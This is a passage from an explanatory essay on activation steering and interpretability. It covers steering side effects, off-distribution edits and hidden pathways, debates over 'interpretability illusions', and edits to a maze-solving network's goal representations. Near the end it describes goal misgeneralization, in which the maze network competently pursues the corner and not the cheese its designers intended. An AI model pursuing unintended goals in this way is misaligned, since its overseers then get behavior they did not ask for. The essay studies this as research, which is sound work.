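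The test splits the two vectors into a shared part, equal to half their sum, and a distinguishing part, equal to half their difference. If the vectors have equal length and cosine similarity *c*, the shared part accounts for (1 + c)/2 of each vector's squared length. When *c* is 0.8, the shared part makes up 90% of the squared length, and only 10% reflects the difference between the frameworks.

For the chatbot, the competing vector could push it to talk customers out of upgrades. If researchers build that vector from prompts as cheerful as the sales prompts, any extra cheerfulness will be in the part the two vectors share, so it can't explain a difference between their effects. The competing vector's own content may also lower recommendations, which would widen the gap, so researchers should also compare each vector with no steering.

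### Telling side effects from consequences

The totals that Ong and colleagues report also include consequences of the intended change. They checked whether the effects come from behaviors that exclude each other by definition. Pairs of behaviors that almost never occur together in ordinary replies made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same share as among all pairs. Mutual exclusion therefore doesn't explain the effects, but ordinary causal consequences of the intended change might still explain some of them.

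A steering vector can affect other behavior through the text of the reply. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so a vector that changes the first sentence can change everything after it. To rule out this effect, researchers could have the model read the same unsteered reply with and without the vector, then compare the activations that encode the other behavior. Any difference must arise inside the network, because the text is the same both times.

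Researchers could test whether that difference depends on the goal by adding the vector and then resetting the goal's base to its original values. The original sales vector moved the chatbot's activations from (1, 0, 0) to (4, 1.5, 1.5). Resetting the first two to (1, 0) leaves (1, 0, 1.5). Cheerfulness is still high, so its rise was a side effect. If a later layer used the selling goal to compute how urgent the reply should sound, the same reset would bring urgency back down, so the rise in urgency would be a consequence of the goal.

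A researcher who mistakes urgency caused by the goal for a side effect, and suppresses it, will understate what the goal does. In a real network, though, testing whether urgency is a side effect requires knowing which activations make up the goal. Without knowing that, researchers can fall back on comparing several steering vectors, as geneticists compare gene variants.

### The least disruptive edit

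The simplest way to shrink side effects is to steer less, but then the intended effect shrinks too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on two sizes of Gemma-2 and finds that side effects generally grow with the intended effect. When it counts a broad range of side effects, no steering method clearly beats asking for the behavior in the prompt. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. This again suggests that side effects depend on the direction of steering as well as its strength.

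Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the edit that disturbs other features least. Their method, COAST, requires the new activations to have the same length as the old ones and to point toward the target direction to a chosen degree. If we picture all vectors of that length as a globe with the target direction at the north pole, the allowed vectors form a line of latitude, and COAST searches along it for the least disruptive one.

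To define damage, let Δ be the change in the activations and *f* the direction of some other feature. The edit changes that feature by f·Δ. Averaging the square of this change over all other features gives

damage = ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is a matrix that records how strongly the features point in each direction. Nobody has a full list of a network's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the activations on ordinary text. An edit then costs more if it moves the activations in a direction where they are usually large.

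The sales chatbot example shows what this can and can't do. Suppose the researchers use their original vector (2, 1, 1) as the target direction and want to push as far along it as before. For simplicity, we ignore the length requirement and give each activation its own penalty.

| Edit | Change in selling goal | Change in cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector, α = 1.5 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Least damage, if cheerfulness costs 4 times as much as the others | +5.1 | +0.4 |
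| Least damage, if cheerfulness costs a quarter as much | +3.0 | +4.0 |

COAST removes most of the side effect when it penalizes changes in cheerfulness heavily, but makes the side effect worse when the penalty is small. The target direction already includes cheerfulness, so raising it is a way to move along that direction with little penalty. COAST doesn't identify which part of the target direction is the goal, so a researcher who wants to study the goal has to find that out separately. Its weights are adjustable, so anyone who suspects that cheerfulness is a side effect could increase the penalty on it.

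Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with six short benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At the same level of steering success, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered with plain vector addition. On Qwen2.5-14B, their measure of damage had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each benchmark. But the comparison includes many steering strengths, and stronger steering both increases the damage and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with strength would correlate strongly with accuracy.

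COAST also performed about as well as a much simpler method that rotates the activations straight toward the target without changing their length. Average accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point in every model, and steering success by about two points at most. Most of the gain over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the length fixed. The benchmarks measure ability, so they wouldn't show whether COAST changes initiative, empathy or other behaviors that Ong and colleagues found to be sensitive.

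Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, trained a replacement for part of the steered layer. This cut one side effect by about two-thirds in two models, but the steered network was no longer the original.

### Steering fewer parts of the network

Another idea is to edit only the parts of the network that carry the behavior. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose which attention heads to steer by patching them one at a time.

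One of their tasks is to make a model answer in verse. They ask it "What is time?" twice, once instructing it to use prose and once to use verse, and keep both answers. Then they rerun the prose prompt with one head's activations patched in from the verse run, and measure how likely the model is to write each answer. The head's score is the log-probability of the verse answer minus that of the prose answer. They repeat this for every head over 50 pairs of prompts, then steer only the heads with the highest scores.

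The experiments covered three models and three tasks. Besides verse, the tasks were making a model decline requests and making it less flattering about a user's poem. Another AI model judged the replies and counted a success only if the reply showed the intended behavior and was also relevant and fluent. Averaged over many settings, the method succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 34% for choosing heads with linear probes, which only detect where information is present, and 27% for choosing heads at random.

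Success rates on new kinds of prompts ranged from 10% to 30% for flattery and from 20% to 80% for verse. On the original prompts, steering a random 3% of the heads could reduce flattery every time, so that task is a weak test of whether the method finds the right heads.

The methods that found the smallest sets of heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, possibly because a few heads must be steered more strongly to produce the same change in behavior. Steering every head gently often worked about as well and reduced accuracy only slightly, though it sometimes made replies less fluent or less relevant.

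Editing a few parts can still change several features, since one head can carry more than one. The score can also credit the wrong heads, because the verse and prose answers differ in more than form. If the verse answer is also gloomier, a head that carries only the gloom will get credit too. For the sales chatbot, this method might find a small set of heads that carry both the selling goal and the cheerfulness, and steering them would raise both.

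### Steering along a curve

Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line. If the network arranges a concept along a curve, a straight line between two points on it passes through activations that the network never produces on its own. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether this causes some of the problems with steering.

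Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged one layer's activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages lie around a loop in the order of the week. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through these points and compared moving from one day to another along the curve with moving in a straight line.

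Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, the activations are only 0.22 from the center. That point is 0.8 from Wednesday and Thursday, about 1 from Tuesday and Friday, and about 1.2 from the other three days. No day is close, so it is hard to say which day the point represents.

Steering along the curve moved the model's probability steadily from each day to the next. Straight-line steering made it jump between days that are not next to each other, and sometimes made words unrelated to the task more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's answers strayed from its natural ones over the whole path, with 0 meaning they never did. They repeated this for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

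| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve was 2.8 times better on average, although the answers still strayed somewhat. The researchers then started from a natural sequence of answers and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the curve in the search. For weekdays, the curve explained 77% of the variation in the activations they found, compared with 42% for a straight line.

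In another experiment, the model read words from a random walk over a five-by-five grid with an arbitrary word in each square, and learned the layout from the text. By fitting a curved surface to the activations, the researchers could move the model's position up or down the grid with little change in its column. This is the closest example in this section to a surgical intervention, because it changes one variable and barely affects a related one.

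Extending this to goals would be hard. In these tasks, the researchers knew in advance how the days or squares relate to each other, and the answer was a single word. Wurgaft and colleagues say the method is still untested on more abstract concepts such as sycophancy, and on longer replies. They also overwrite the activations instead of adding to them. This hardly matters when the only question is which day comes next, but in a conversation it might erase other things the layer encodes, such as what the customer asked.

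Natural activations can also include the side effect a researcher wants to avoid. The sales chatbot's average activations were (1, 1, 1) on neutral prompts and (3, 2, 2) on sales prompts. If its sales talk is always cheerful, any path that stays among its ordinary activations must raise cheerfulness along with the selling goal. The clean edit to (4, 1.5, 0) avoids this only by making the chatbot sell hard in a flat tone, which it may never do on its own. A researcher may have to choose between an edit that adds cheerfulness and one that puts the network in a state it does not normally reach.

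## Whether an edited network still works as it normally does

An edit can change a network's behavior through a mechanism the network doesn't ordinarily use. Suppose the sales chatbot never sells hard in a flat tone, so no conversation gives it activations like (4, 1.5, 0). Training shaped its later layers on activations that conversations produce, so it didn't determine how those layers respond to this one. If the edited chatbot recommends the premium plan, it may be using the mechanism behind its ordinary sales talk or one that only the edit activates. Researchers who edit a goal usually want to learn about the ordinary mechanism.

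### States that no prompt produces

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether three common kinds of edit produce off-distribution activations, meaning patterns that a network doesn't produce on ordinary inputs. One adds a difference-of-means vector. Another replaces a layer's activations with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds activations from a few features at a time. The third is distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping activations along it has the intended effect.

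For each method, they compared the edited activations with the natural ones that the edits were meant to imitate. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud have to move to match another. With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. The edits often had the intended effect on behavior anyway, so checking behavior alone would often have missed this difference.

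An edit can push activations outside their normal range simply because of geometry. Suppose two activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Patching the second activation from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the center. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex regions without this problem are boxes whose sides line up with the individual units.

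*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. The proof only rules out exact matches, so an edited state can still be very close to a natural one. Rejecting every edit that lacks an exact match would rule out nearly all steering experiments. An edit should instead be judged by whether the later layers respond to the edited state as they would to a natural one.

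### A circuit worked by hand

Grant and colleagues built a circuit small enough that we can follow every step. Four activations feed three units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Activation 4 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
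| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The circuit's score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means the input belongs to class A. The natural A states are A1 = (1, 0, 1, 0) and A2 = (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are B1 = (0, 0, 1, 0) and B2 = (0, 0, 1, 1).

Some changes don't affect this circuit. Adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to A1 gives (3, 0, 6, −3), which is nothing like a natural state. But the extra input to unit 1 is 0.75 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, unit 2 gets no extra input, and the extra input to unit 3 is 2 − 5 + 3 = 0. Directions like this one make up the *null space* of the weights.

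Grant and colleagues consider such changes harmless to many claims about what a network computes, as is any change that makes no difference to any later layer. For example, if the later layers use only the sign of some number, patching in a smaller positive value may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output will be the same. The change could still mislead someone making a claim about the individual weights, or about a layer between the edit and the output.

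The A states average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the B states average (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference-of-means vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to B1 and B2 gives the last two rows of this table.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
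| B1 edited (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 edited (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B inputs now count as A, so the edit looks completely successful judged by the answers alone. But the edited B1 gets its whole score from unit 3, which computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. No natural input activates unit 3. Grant and colleagues call a part like this a *hidden pathway*, because it is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects behavior after an edit.

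The edited B2 looks more ordinary because it activates unit 1 by the same amount as A1 does. Everything after the three units therefore receives the same numbers as it does for A1 and works the same way. But unit 1 computes 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.25 − 0.5, and the 0.25 comes from the fourth activation, which is 0 in both A states. Without that input, unit 1 would output 0 and the score would be 0.

### Moving the edit back

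Grant and colleagues suggest checking an edit by *projection*. The researcher moves the edited activations to the nearest point among the weighted averages of natural A states, then runs the network from there. In this circuit, those averages form the line segment from A1 to A2. Its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the nearest point to both edited states, and the score there is 0. The flip to A disappears, and they conclude that the edit worked only because it left the natural region.

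This conclusion is limited because the edit landed on the midpoint between the two A states, which the circuit doesn't classify as A. There, unit 1 computes 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0, unit 2 computes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and unit 3 computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Any edit that projected there would fail the test, however it worked. Every other point on the segment between the A states scores above 0, so the test result depends on the edit landing exactly on the midpoint.

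The test can also pass an edit that it should fail. Suppose 60% of A inputs were A1. The difference of means would then be (0.6, 0.4, 0, −0.5), and B1 would become (0.6, 0.4, 1, −0.5). Unit 3 would again produce the whole score of 0.5. But the nearest point on the segment would be (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0), where unit 1 outputs 0.05, so the flip would still occur after projection. It would be better to treat the projected edit as a new experiment than to use it to judge the original edit.

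Grant and colleagues also suggest recording which units are active before and after an edit. This would catch unit 3 in the edited B1 but miss the edited B2, where only the source of unit 1's input is unusual.

### Changes that appear only in some contexts

A hidden pathway can also cause problems later. Grant and colleagues extend their circuit with a layer that chooses among answers A, B and C and also receives a signal from the context. The score for A is unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is unit 3 plus the context signal minus 1. The layer picks the answer with the highest score, and ties go to the earlier letter.

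Unit 3 outputs 0 on natural inputs, so C can win only if the context signal is above 1.25. In the edited B1, unit 3 outputs 0.5. A and B tie at 0.25 and the layer outputs A, as the researcher intended, but C now wins whenever the signal is above 0.75. At a signal of 1, the layer outputs A for a natural A1 but C for the edited B1. A researcher who tested the edit only at signals below 0.75 would miss this difference.

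Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioral change*. An edit to the chatbot might seem only to encourage sales when customers ask about opening hours, but do something quite different when a customer asks for a refund. Nobody can test every context, so they recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting how far the edits move activations from natural ones, leaving out differences that later layers ignore.

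### Edits found by search

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent off-distribution edits, and tested their remedy on *distributed alignment search*, which starts from a guess about the steps a network goes through. For example, one test sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and that John gave some milk to someone, but stops just before that person's name. GPT-2, a small language model, usually fills in "Mary". A plausible guess is that the network works out whether the repeated name, here John, came first or second, and then outputs the other name.

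To find where the network keeps that information, a researcher takes pairs of sentences that differ in the order of the names and picks a direction *v*. Let *h* be the activations for one sentence and *p* how far they lie along *v*, and let *p′* be the same measurement for the other sentence. The edit is

h′ = h + (p′ − p)v

which swaps the position along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. If *v* carries the order of the names, the model should now answer "John". An optimizer adjusts *v* until this happens as often as possible, without touching the network's weights. The researcher then tries new pairs of sentences. The share of edits that produce the answer the guess predicts is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

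A difference-of-means vector depends only on how two sets of activations differ. This search is instead trained on the outcome, so it will find any direction that changes the answer, regardless of how it does so.

The remedy is to penalize, during the search, the distance between each edited state and the average of the natural states that have the values the edit was supposed to produce. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.

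Staying close to natural states also helped directions transfer to classes outside the search. Across 30 searches on the artificial task, each extra 0.1 of distance from natural states went with about 3.4 percentage points less accuracy on those classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

But Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee the removal of hidden pathways. In their own circuit, both edited B states are 0.5 from the average A state, though only one of them uses unit 3. The penalty would also pull edits toward that average, which is the midpoint that the circuit doesn't classify as A. Averaging makes more sense when a class forms a single cluster, as in the artificial task. Manifold steering, which Wurgaft and colleagues tested on weekdays and months, is another way to stay near natural states.

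### A direction that reads one unit and writes to another

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a search can succeed in a part of the network that doesn't normally do the task. Their toy network copies a number x. It turns x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third activation. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

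Now suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two activations. Before the patch, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Along this direction, the two inputs differ only because their first activations differ by 4, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two activations. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network normally gives the same output for an input of 5, but here the third activation is still 1. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first activation, which the output ignores, and changes the output through the second, which is normally zero.

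Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little to this task. They searched for one direction there and another in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs that later layers read from. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later components can't read. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no preference is left.

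| Edit | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the unreadable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the feed-forward block depended on a part of the direction that the rest of the network can't use. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward result an *illusion*. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the result is little evidence of what the block learned. The residual stream direction did well in all three tests, so the method can find real structure.

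They expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks between two components that exchange information. If so, the search will usually find a direction that works in the block, whether or not the network uses the block for the task. Success is then about equally probable on both hypotheses, which on the comparative view means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that in the toy network, the third activation, the direction everyone agrees is genuine, also fails the test. After they remove the part of that direction that does not affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

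The same test gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the genuine direction does worse. If we rescale both shortened directions to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, both give 5. Either way, the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the three activations would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that it makes sense in a real network because attention heads and feed-forward blocks do different jobs, so a rotation that mixed them would describe the network less well.

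The two teams also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, though GPT-2 gets the task right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that halving the model's preference is a large effect for one component, since several such components together could change the answer. In a second experiment, about facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, they searched for a new direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair may only return the other fact's answer. They say researchers should train on many examples and test on different ones.

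The teams still agree about much of what happens in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues reran the search and got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. It makes sense to call the feed-forward direction an illusion if someone concludes from the shift in the model's answer that GPT-2 normally uses this block to determine which name came first, but not if they only want to shift the answer.

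### Maps that can align anything

Distributed alignment search usually looks for straight directions, but a network might encode information in more complicated ways. A researcher could allow for this by passing the activations through a flexible, reversible function, making the swap, and then reversing the function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the function is flexible enough, this procedure can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it.

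The proof makes four other assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Each layer must keep all the information about the input and must have, for each possible output, some state that would produce it. The algorithm's steps must also fit into the network's order of layers. Roughly, a function with perfect information about the network could then work like a lookup table. It could recognize both inputs from their activations, work out the algorithm's answer, and insert a state that produces this answer, so the function would be carrying out the algorithm for the network.

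In experiments on a task with two names, flexible functions reached 100% accuracy in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear directions came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked how well the model did the task.

Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible function had low accuracy on names that weren't in its training data. This suggests two checks for anyone who finds a goal direction by searching. The direction should work in new kinds of conversation, and the same search should fail in a copy of the network with random weights.

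Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the proof to an old worry in philosophy that any physical system carries out any computation if the definition is loose enough. They observe that the functions the proof needs look gerrymandered.

This proof does not apply when the search is restricted to straight directions, but the broader problem remains. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, and affects nothing else in the model. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A search could choose the direction halfway between this one and the neuron's. Patching from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" would then make the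 model write "are" instead of "is". Gender would seem to control the number of the verb, although it does not.

Real models already encode many features that they don't use for a given task, so this problem can arise without anyone adding a neuron. The researchers used linear maps to find such *parasite features* in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the agreement task, the direction that controls the verb is active on ordinary inputs, unlike the silent one in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, so looking for normally silent directions would not reveal the problem.

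A search for the chatbot's selling goal could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one feature records that a conversation is about sales, but nothing later uses it to choose recommendations, and a separate feature makes the word "premium" more likely. A direction that combines the two features would make the chatbot recommend the plan whenever a researcher patched it in from a sales conversation. The researcher might then report a goal that turns on in sales conversations and causes recommendations, although the two features are unconnected in the unedited chatbot. More generally, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and a simpler model agree under every corresponding intervention, that doesn't settle where the network represents each variable.

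### What a state can do and what it normally does

Grant and colleagues conclude that how much harm an off-distribution edit does depends on the claim it is meant to support, and they admit that they have no general way to tell harmful edits from harmless ones. I think they are right that we need to know the claim before we judge the edit. If a company claims only that a vector makes its chatbot sell harder, a hidden pathway doesn't count against the claim, though dormant changes still do. If researchers claim that the chatbot's ordinary recommendations come from a selling goal, the edit has to work through whatever normally produces those recommendations. Similarly, redirecting a maze-solving network by editing one of its states shows that the state can drive behavior, but leaves open whether it normally does.

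In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that steering vectors worked without recreating the state in which the model ordinarily does the task. In two settings, one with a Llama model, they compared the vectors with the change in activations that the task naturally produces. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and produced 54% and 82% of the effect they used as a reference. Steering at the natural scale did almost nothing, and replacing one layer's activations with the natural target gave less than 2% of the gain from patching all the remaining layers.

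One edit seems to have reached the model's ordinary mechanism. Researchers trained a model to track a changing value and supervised its intermediate steps. When they changed the stored value, the model applied the next operation to the new value. This is better evidence than a changed answer, because the rest of the computation used the edited value.

Researchers can also run an edit in reverse, on inputs where the behavior occurs naturally. Subtracting (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) from A1 and A2 in the worked circuit gives (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). Both score 0 because units 1 and 2, which normally produce the answer A, turn off, and unit 3 stays off. These states are also off-distribution, but the edit stops the behavior by turning off the units that normally cause it, whereas adding the vector to B1 bypassed those units.

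Even this can mislead if we look only at the output. In the toy network that copies numbers, patching from 1 into 5 along the illusory direction gives (3, −2, 5), and the output falls to 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1. The third activation is still 5, but the normally inactive second activation cancels most of it. To distinguish this cancellation from removal of the signal, a researcher has to check the activations that normally produce the behavior.

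## What edits to goal representations have shown

The four views are easiest to test on the maze-solving network mentioned earlier, because anyone can watch where it goes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed its route by editing its activations. They believed they were the first to locate goal representations inside a trained network of this kind.

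### Cheese or corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. At every step, it receives a picture of the maze and picks a move. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned nearly the same reward.

In new mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner instead. AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system competently pursues something its designers didn't intend.

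Whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner is fairly predictable. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was less likely to go for cheese that was farther away. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although only steps would matter to an ideal maze-solver. They concluded that the network has at least two goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

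### Editing the map of the cheese

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze, for 32,768 activations in all. By looking at pictures of the grids, the researchers found 11 channels that are most active at the cheese's position.

They then ran the network on one maze while replacing these 11 channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the route mostly through the cheese's position, but also through something else they carry.

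A control with 11 randomly chosen channels supports both points. It measured the average change in the network's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place (0.88 out of 1.26), and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker support than they would expect if the channels encoded only position. The changes are small partly because most squares in a maze presumably allow little choice of move.

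One edit changed a single activation. The researchers removed the cheese, picked a target square, and set the matching activation in channel 55 to 5.5. The network often headed for that square. They measured this with the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path. For a three-step path with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71.

On 13-by-13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 over all possible targets. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. These scores are not the probabilities of reaching the target. If every move on a ten-step path had probability 0.647, the agent would follow that path to the target without a wrong turn 1.3% of the time, though it could still get there after a wrong turn.

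Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also use information about the cheese that these channels don't carry. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the network's usual path to the corner.

### Two vectors that work in only one direction

Mini and colleagues also built a cheese vector by subtracting the layer's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect.

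To make a corner vector, the researchers altered the maze so that a path reached the extreme top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make this less likely, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which surprised the researchers because the network had never trained with such additions.

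Someone who walks to the kitchen for cheese both wants cheese and believes it is there, and changing either one would change where they go. Likewise, these results look like control over what the network wants, but they could also come from changing what it registers. Suppose the cheese's pull equals the strength of the network's desire for cheese multiplied by how clearly it registers the cheese, and the corner's pull is always 0.5. Suppose also that the agent, unlike the real network, can report whether there is any cheese.

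| | Desire | Registers cheese | Pull of the cheese | Route | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | Cheese | Cheese |
| Edit to the belief | 1 | 0 | 0 | Corner | No cheese |
| Edit to the desire | 0 | 1 | 0 | Corner | Cheese |

Both edits send the agent to the corner, so only the report distinguishes them. The real network's only response to the cheese's position is to go there or not, so its behavior provides no second test like the report.

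Still, several results suggest that the cheese vector changes something like a belief. In two of the mazes the researchers show, subtracting it had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a third it didn't. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. That limit fits a belief about the cheese's position better than a desire for cheese, which shouldn't depend on exactly where the cheese is.

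If the vector only signals that there is cheese at a certain spot, that would also explain why adding it failed. The network did not reach the cheese in 28.6% of the larger set of mazes, so a stronger desire for cheese could have improved its performance. But a signal that the cheese is there adds no new information if the network has already detected it.

The corner vector might be a better candidate for a desire, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of reaching the corner. But they built the vector from a maze with an extra path at the top right, so it might instead make the network act as if that path existed. This would explain why subtracting the vector does nothing, since the original maze has no such path to remove.

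The network may also have no separate state for wanting cheese. Its weights may send it toward whatever the channels mark, in which case the desire is in the weights and no edit to these activations could change the desire alone. Or the channels may mark squares worth going to, which would combine a belief and a desire. Training on a single reward put no pressure on the network to represent the two separately.

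### Four verdicts on the maze network

On the strict view, none of these edits shows that the network's goal affects its route, because even changing a single activation can't change a goal without also changing its base. The conclusion would be the same if the 40% and 11% figures were swapped.

The permissive view accepts the edits but requires specifying which variable they changed. If the variable is the network's representation of the cheese's position, then the 11 channels are at least part of its base, and the edit to channel 55 is good evidence that this representation affects the route. If the variable is the desire for cheese, the represented position is a separate cause of the route, so changing it confounds the result. The 11% is a problem either way, because it shows that the channels carry other information that affects the route.

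Even for position, the target alone doesn't determine the effect. The same target gave a score of 0.647 or 0.695 depending on which channels the researchers edited, although they also used different strengths (5.5 for the single channel and 1.0 for all 11).

The maze study holds up better under the constitutive view, which concerns the parts that make up the activity of seeking cheese. A part that tracks the cheese belongs to that activity, whether we call it a belief or a desire. The study also comes close to Craver and colleagues' three matched experiments. Channel 55 is active where the cheese is, and activating it at another location sends the agent to that location. The suppression experiment fits less well, because subtracting the cheese vector changes the whole layer, not just the 11 channels.

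The edits may also not match the strength of the values that real cheese produces, because the researchers chose 5.5 by trying a range of values on one maze instead of copying those values. Real cheese works better than the edits, so the 11 channels can't be the only parts involved.

On the comparative view, results should be judged by which explanations they make less likely. The results with random channels and with mazes that have the cheese in the same place count strongly against general disruption. They don't help distinguish belief from desire, because both accounts predict that moving the marked position moves the agent. The failure of addition is weak evidence that the vector carries position rather than desire. For example, if that failure had a probability of 0.6 given position and 0.2 given desire, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and someone who began with 50% confidence in position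 would move to 75%.

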